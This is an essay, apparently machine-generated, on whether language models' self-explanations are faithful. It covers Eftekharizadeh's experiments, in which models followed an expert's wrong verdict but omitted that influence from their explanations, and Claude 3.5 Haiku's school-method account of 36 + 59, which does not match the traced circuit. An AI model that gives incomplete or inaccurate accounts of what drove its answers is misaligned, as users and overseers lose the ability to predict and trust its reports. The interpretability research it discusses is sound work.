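Qwen3-1.7B showed no measurable effect, and the largest effect in Qwen3-8B was about 0.0001. Llama-3.2-3B showed an effect of 0.0028, clearly more than a random direction with similar statistical properties produced. But Eftekharizadeh also fitted a direction by the same procedure after scrambling the option labels. This meaningless direction produced 61 to 76 percent of the effect, when the study's criterion was less than half.

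A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, partly passed. Replacing the value had an effect of 0.00047, larger than either control's in every run, but erasing the direction had no clear effect. The replacement also changed the model's activity about three times as much as the scrambled control did and about twelve times as much as the random one, which could explain its larger effect. In addition, changing the option that the expert named also changed whether the expert agreed with the answer under discussion, so the model may have responded only to the disagreement.

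Eftekharizadeh concludes that these tests did not establish that the explanations use the expert's sentence. The models might still use it through a route the tests didn't cover, so whether the explanations are grounded remains open. The behavioural results do show that the explanations leave out an important influence.

### Why autonomy does not excuse the omission

The autonomy of psychology is a good defence for leaving an attention head out of a self-explanation. On this view, a self-explanation describes the model at the level of reasons, so it needn't match what researchers find in the network. But the defence doesn't justify leaving out "I chose (X) because an expert had concluded it was (X)." That is an ordinary reason, the kind a patient gives for taking a medicine, and it belongs to the same level as "(X) fits the facts in the question."

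Woodward's test of conditional irrelevance gives the same result. If the facts in the question were all that mattered at this level, then removing the expert's sentence while keeping those facts fixed would make no difference. In fact, the share of (X) answers falls from roughly 88 percent to 22 percent. At least

(88 − 22) ÷ 88 = 75 percent

of the (X) answers therefore depended on the sentence. A model that credited the expert whenever the sentence had made the difference would do so in about three quarters of these cases or more, while these models did so in about 3 percent at most.

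This argument uses only the models' answers and explanations, so its evidence comes from the same level as the explanations it tests. Even a philosopher who thought that evidence about circuits could never count against a self-explanation would have to accept it. If explanations in terms of reasons have their own standards, one of them is surely that an explanation should include the reason that determined the answer.

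The model's omission is also harder to understand than that of Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, who had no reason to think a pair's position affected their choice. An expert's verdict is a very plausible reason for an answer, and an onlooker who read the prompt and saw the model choose (X) would probably have guessed that the verdict was the reason.

### Justifying an answer or saying what caused it

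A better defence is that the models were justifying the answer rather than reporting what caused it. A scientist who argues for a hypothesis doesn't have to mention that a colleague's remark first suggested it. Eftekharizadeh's prompt ended with "Why did you choose (X)? Because", which could be read as a request for arguments in favour of (X).

But (X) was always wrong, so the facts in the question didn't support it, and the expert's verdict was arguably the best reason anyone could have given for it. The explanations were therefore poor justifications too. The scientist is also in a different position, because she would keep her hypothesis if she learned that her colleague had been joking, whereas the models would mostly have given another answer without the expert.

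We can also test this defence by asking about the cause directly. If a model leaves out the expert only because it interprets "why" as a request for justification, it should report the expert's influence when the question rules out that reading. Li and colleagues came close to this test when they asked whether an answer would change without the hint, using examples chosen so that about half would change. Untrained Qwen3-8B, which Eftekharizadeh also tested, predicted a change only 8.6 percent of the time. A bare hint differs from an expert's opinion, and an untrained model may misunderstand the question. Still, the result suggests that the ambiguity of "why" is not the main problem. The question is also answerable, since the same model answered it well after training.

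An explanation needs to mention the expert even when the user can see that sentence in the prompt, because the user can't see that it determined the answer. An explanation that cites only the facts suggests that the model would have chosen (X) on the facts alone. A user who believed this would make bad predictions about the model's answers to questions that don't mention an expert.

The defence works better for influences that are not reasons. Eftekharizadeh notes that models tend to favour options near the start of a list. A model could say "I chose (A) partly because it came first" in plain language, so autonomy doesn't justify leaving it out either. But coming first is no reason to think that (A) is correct, and Davidson's climber shows that a cause of an action need not be a reason for it. A model that doesn't mention the order may therefore have properly answered a user who asked for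 its reasons, but the same answer is incomplete if the user asked what affected its choice.

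## How a language model adds, and how it says it adds

The explanations that left out the expert's opinion were incomplete. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, gave complete steps for an addition, but they don't match the circuit that Lindsey and colleagues traced. They asked the model for 36 + 59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked it to explain briefly how it got that, it said it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens, 3 + 5 + 1, to get 9. Children learn this method at school, and Marr's cash register might use it too.

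### The circuit for 36 + 59

The researchers traced the sum through a readable substitute for the model's MLPs. The substitute is made of features, units that each tend to be active for something recognisable. To find out what a feature responds to during addition, they gave the model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted which ones activated the feature.

The traced circuit has two main paths. One estimates the size of the sum. Features for numbers of roughly the right size feed a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which in turn feeds a feature for sums near 92. The other works out the last digit. Features for the last digits of the two numbers feed one for adding a number that ends in 6 to a number that ends in 9, which feeds a feature for sums that end in 5. The paths then combine to give 95, the only number close to 92 that ends in 5.

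The Anthropic team also tested whether the two paths are separate in the original model. When they suppressed the feature for the last digit of either number, the last-digit path stopped working but the estimate stayed mostly intact. When they suppressed features for the size of either number, the estimate failed but the last-digit path still worked.

The feature for 6 and 9 works like an entry in a memorised table of one-digit sums, and the model also uses it outside plain arithmetic. It was active in a table of astronomical observations, where a measurement that began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes had to end at minute 45. It was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which appeared in 1995 because volume 1 appeared in 1960. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) similarly found that Llama models use one arithmetic circuit for symbols,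 computer code and word problems.

Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples are successes. Even in those, they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms, and their diagrams depend on their own judgement about which features belong together. The method also copies the attention patterns from the original run without explaining them. However, when they repeated the analysis on the conversation in which the model explained its answer of 95, they found the same features behind that answer.

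The researchers concluded that the model can add but has no insight into how it does so. They said it learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, whereas training directly shaped the circuits it uses to add. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says more cautiously that the mismatch "may reflect" this difference. The idea is plausible, but the study did not test it or whether the model's explanation is grounded.

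### Four readings of the explanation

If the explanation only states which function the model computed, namely that it took two numbers and returned their sum, then the evidence supports it. The answer is right, and the features respond to the two numbers in ways that suit addition. But the same evidence would support any explanation that mentioned adding, so it gives no reason to think the model carried the 1.

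The explanation might instead be a justification, an argument that 95 is correct:

36 + 59 = (30 + 50) + (6 + 9) = 80 + 15 = 95

The argument is sound, and a reader can check it without knowing anything about the model. But the model was asked how it got 95, and, like the pupil who copied from his neighbour, it could give this argument however it got the answer.

The explanation is false as a description of steps that the model wrote out. The transcript alone shows that the model answered in one word, with no written working before 95. A separate question is whether a model that does a sum in writing relies on the carry it writes down.

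Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, tested this in Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model. On problems that the model finished both with and without written working, its accuracy was 6.2 percentage points higher with it. Dalton then let the model continue a piece of written working while preventing it from attending to selected passages. Hiding the passage that used a carry changed the digit in that column about as often as hiding a random passage. Hiding both that passage and the one before it, where the carry usually came from, changed the digit significantly more often than hiding a random pair. Other digits changed too, and the model sometimes failed to finish, so losing the carry may not fully explain the effect. This is some evidence that written carries matter in Olmo, but Claude 3.5 Haiku might differ.

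The remaining possibility is that the explanation describes what happened inside the forward pass that produced 95. If so, some internal state recorded the carry and raised the tens digit from 8 to 9. Read strictly, the word "then" in the explanation also implies that the model finished adding the ones before it added the tens. The traced circuit is substantial evidence against both claims. Lindsey and colleagues describe no feature for a carry or for the sum of 3 and 5, and the tens digit seems to come from the estimate, which the model computes in parallel with the last digit. But this evidence rests partly on the absence of a carry from a description that is incomplete.

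### A test for the carry

An interchange intervention could provide better evidence. Let a₁ and a₀ be the tens and ones digits of the first number, and b₁ and b₀ those of the second. For sums below 100, the school method is then

U = the last digit of a₀ + b₀

C = 1 if a₀ + b₀ ≥ 10, otherwise 0

T = a₁ + b₁ + C

answer = 10T + U

For 36 + 59, U is 5, C is 1 and T is 9. If an experimenter sets C to 0 and changes nothing else, T becomes 8 and the answer becomes 85.

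The two-path mechanism has no C. It can be written as

R = the approximate size of the sum

answer = the number close to R that ends in U

The ones still affect the tens digit, but only by contributing to the size of the two numbers. The model's mistakes would not be enough to tell the two procedures apart. It could answer 85 because it failed to carry, or because it estimated the sum at 87 and got the last digit right.

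Nobody knows where a carry would be in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but the activity that represents the pair 6 and 9 is a sensible place to look. An experimenter could replace it with the corresponding activity from 21 + 14. The last digits of those numbers also add up to 5, but without a carry. Three results are especially informative:

- If the model answers 85, the replaced activity included a carry.
- If it still answers 95, the activity affected only the last digit, as the two-path mechanism predicts.
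- If it answers 35, the experimenter has also moved the size or the tens digit of the other sum.

Lindsey and colleagues report no such test. In the citation of *Polymer*, they replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9, and the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. But 9 + 9 also requires a carry, so both accounts predict that the tens digit will stay the same. In another experiment, on 36 + 59, they suppressed the feature for the final 6, and the model answered 98, as if it were adding 9 to 9. When they suppressed the feature for the final 9, it answered 91, although adding 6 to 6 would give a last digit of 2. They warn against reading much into such numbers.

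### Searches for a carry in other models

Researchers have since run versions of the carry test on open models. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses the school method as its causal model for two-digit addition. Swapping activity at the last token seemed to locate the carry in the middle layers of a Llama model. But in the test pairs, the carry always varied with the tens digit of the answer, so the swaps had probably moved that digit. A pair such as 36 + 59 and 21 + 14 avoids this problem, because moving the carry from the second sum into the first gives 85, while moving the tens digit gives 35.

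The carry that Sutter and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B seems to have been spurious, since the model added almost as well without it. They also moved the model's internal state to many points on the plane used by their alignment map and recorded the answers. Sums with and without a carry differed along one diagonal of this plane, but moving the state along the other diagonal changed the answer by ten. In subject-verb agreement, a genuine case, the original states already lay in the regions that produced the matching singular or plural verbs. An answer of 85 from Claude would therefore need the same checks. Sutter and colleagues add that Llama may still store a carry in a non-linear form.

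Dalton found that simple classifiers could detect carries in Olmo's internal activity, but changing that activity did not reliably change the answer as a carry would. Changing it with a learned rotation produced the whole predicted answer in 1 of 64 cases in an early version of the model and 8 of 64 in the final one. Directly copying activity from just before the model calculated the relevant column never produced the whole predicted answer. Dalton says *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) has the same gap, since it detected carry information in Llama-3-8B-Instruct without showing that the model uses it.

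Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, had more success with the digits. In Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 models, they found groups of neurons that affected mainly one digit of the answer. In one example, they copied the activity of the neurons for the ones digit from 261 + 512 = 773 into 347 + 231, and the answer changed from 578 to 573. Such swaps worked for about half the additions in Llama 3 8B.

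Baeumel and colleagues then tried sums that needed a carry, with 347 + 415 = 762 as the source. If the neurons for the ones digit also passed on a carry, the answer to 347 + 231 should have become 582. Instead, the probability of answers like 572, which have the new last digit but no carry, rose much more than that of answers like 582. They infer that Llama 3 8B probably handles carries by a separate mechanism. So a model can work digit by digit, as the explanation implies, without carrying in the way the explanation describes.

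### Models that seem to carry

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How do autoregressive transformers solve full addition?*, found better evidence of carrying in three older open models. These models read numbers one digit at a time and write the answer from left to right. To write the 7 in 44 + 28 = 72, a model must already have information about the ones, although it hasn't written them yet. The researchers found attention heads that look one column ahead, and stopped the two most influential ones from attending to that column. The table gives the percentage of sums with a single carry that each model got right:

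| Model | Before | After blocking the two heads | After blocking random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 99.3 | 1.5 | 96.8 |
| Llama2-7B | 91.2 | 17.5 | 88.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 99.2 | 34.8 | 97.0 |

Almost all the changed answers were correct except for a missing carry, such as 62 for 44 + 28. This is close to the result that the carry test is meant to detect. But blocking the heads removes everything they pass on about the next column, not only a carry. A model that relied on estimates might also give an answer in the eighties for 36 + 59 if it had only the tens digits, 3 and 5.

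These models don't fully follow the school method either. When a carry had to pass through four columns, Mistral-7B predicted the leading digit correctly only 30 percent of the time. A child who works from right to left repeats the same step in each column, so a long chain of carries needs no new skill.

The clearest cases come from small transformers that learned nothing but arithmetic. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2025), in *Arithmetic in Transformers Explained*, trained such networks on numbers of 5 to 15 digits, and most of those that only added were right more than 99.999 percent of the time. They found that the networks sort each pair of digits into three classes:

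- 10 or more: this column produces a carry.
- 9: this column produces a carry only if it receives one.
- 8 or less: this column does not produce a carry.

The networks then settle the uncertain cases from right to left. In 44444 + 55556, the ones add up to 10 and every other pair adds up to 9, so the carry passes through every column and the answer is 100000. A network has to work out this carry before it writes the first digit. To check what each component did, Quirke and colleagues replaced its output with its average output over many problems and looked at which digits and kinds of sum went wrong. All fifteen of the two-layer networks in their larger comparison had components for the same subtasks.

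If one of these networks could describe how it added 00036 and 00059, "I carried the 1" would be a true description. It would be false only if it meant that the network finished the ones before starting on the tens, because the network works out the carries first and then writes the tens before the ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku gives the same answer, but if the traced circuit is right, the same description is false of its forward pass.

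Some models may do something in between. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied Qwen3-4B as it added three ten-digit numbers. They describe the carry into a column by a continuous quantity,

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

where r₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ the sum in the column after that, and so on. The correct carry is Φ rounded down. For the tens column of 36 + 59, Φ is 15/10 = 1.5, so the carry is 1. The model's internal activity changed smoothly with Φ, and its mistakes were most common when Φ was close to a whole number, where a small error changes the carry. Among other models, *AI-rithmetic* (2026) found that many mistakes in addition came from carrying when a column added up to 9, or failing to carry when it added up to 10. (Another common mistake was to shift the digits of one number sideways.)

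If Qwen3-4B does use an estimate of Φ, it passes something from column to column, but the 1 appears only when it rounds the estimate. "I carried the 1" would be a fair summary, but it would not help explain why the model makes its mistakes. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) notes that there is still no unified account of how language models do arithmetic, so the mechanism in one model is weak evidence about the mechanism in another.

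### For and against the model's explanation

A defender of Claude 3.5 Haiku could take "carried the 1" loosely, to mean that the ones digits raised the tens digit, which is true. If the second number had been 53, the correct answer would have been 89, and the model's estimate would have been lower because it depends on the whole of both numbers. The model also combined the 6 and the 9, which matches its explanation. The researchers had asked it to be brief, and the school method may be the nearest familiar description of what it did. The traced circuit is also incomplete because the tracing doesn't explain the attention patterns. Wang and colleagues found carrying in the attention heads of other models, so Claude may carry in a way that the researchers missed.

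Under the loose meaning, the explanation is true of every model that adds correctly, because the right tens digit always depends on the ones, whether a model carries, estimates or looks up the whole sum in a table. The defence therefore turns a claim about steps back into a claim about the function. The explanation also includes 3 + 5 + 1 as a separate step, which the loose meaning doesn't cover. And it leaves out the estimate, which is more than an implementation detail, since a person who added that way could say in plain English, "It had to be in the nineties and end in 5."

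The explanation is probably false as an account of the forward pass. The best reason to doubt this is that a carry may have gone undetected, and a carry test on Claude 3.5 Haiku could reduce that doubt considerably.

The table below lists the verdicts. To use it for another self-explanation, a judge should fill in the first three columns before looking at any results.

| What the report commits to | Level | Test | Result for "I carried the 1" |
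|---|---|---|---|
| The model added the two numbers | Computational | Compare its answers with the correct sums over many inputs | Supported |
| The stated steps show that the answer is right | None, since this is a justification | Check the argument | Supported |
| The model wrote these steps before it answered | None, since this concerns the text | Read the transcript | False |
| An internal state recorded a carry and raised the tens digit | Algorithmic | Remove the carry, keep the last digit and the estimate fixed, and look for 85 | Not run on this model; the traced circuit counts against it |
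| The model finished the ones before it added the tens | Algorithmic | Find a state for each step and check that the tens depend on the finished ones | The traced circuit counts against it |
| The report depends on how the model added | None, since this concerns grounding | Change the method of adding and see whether the report changes | Untested |
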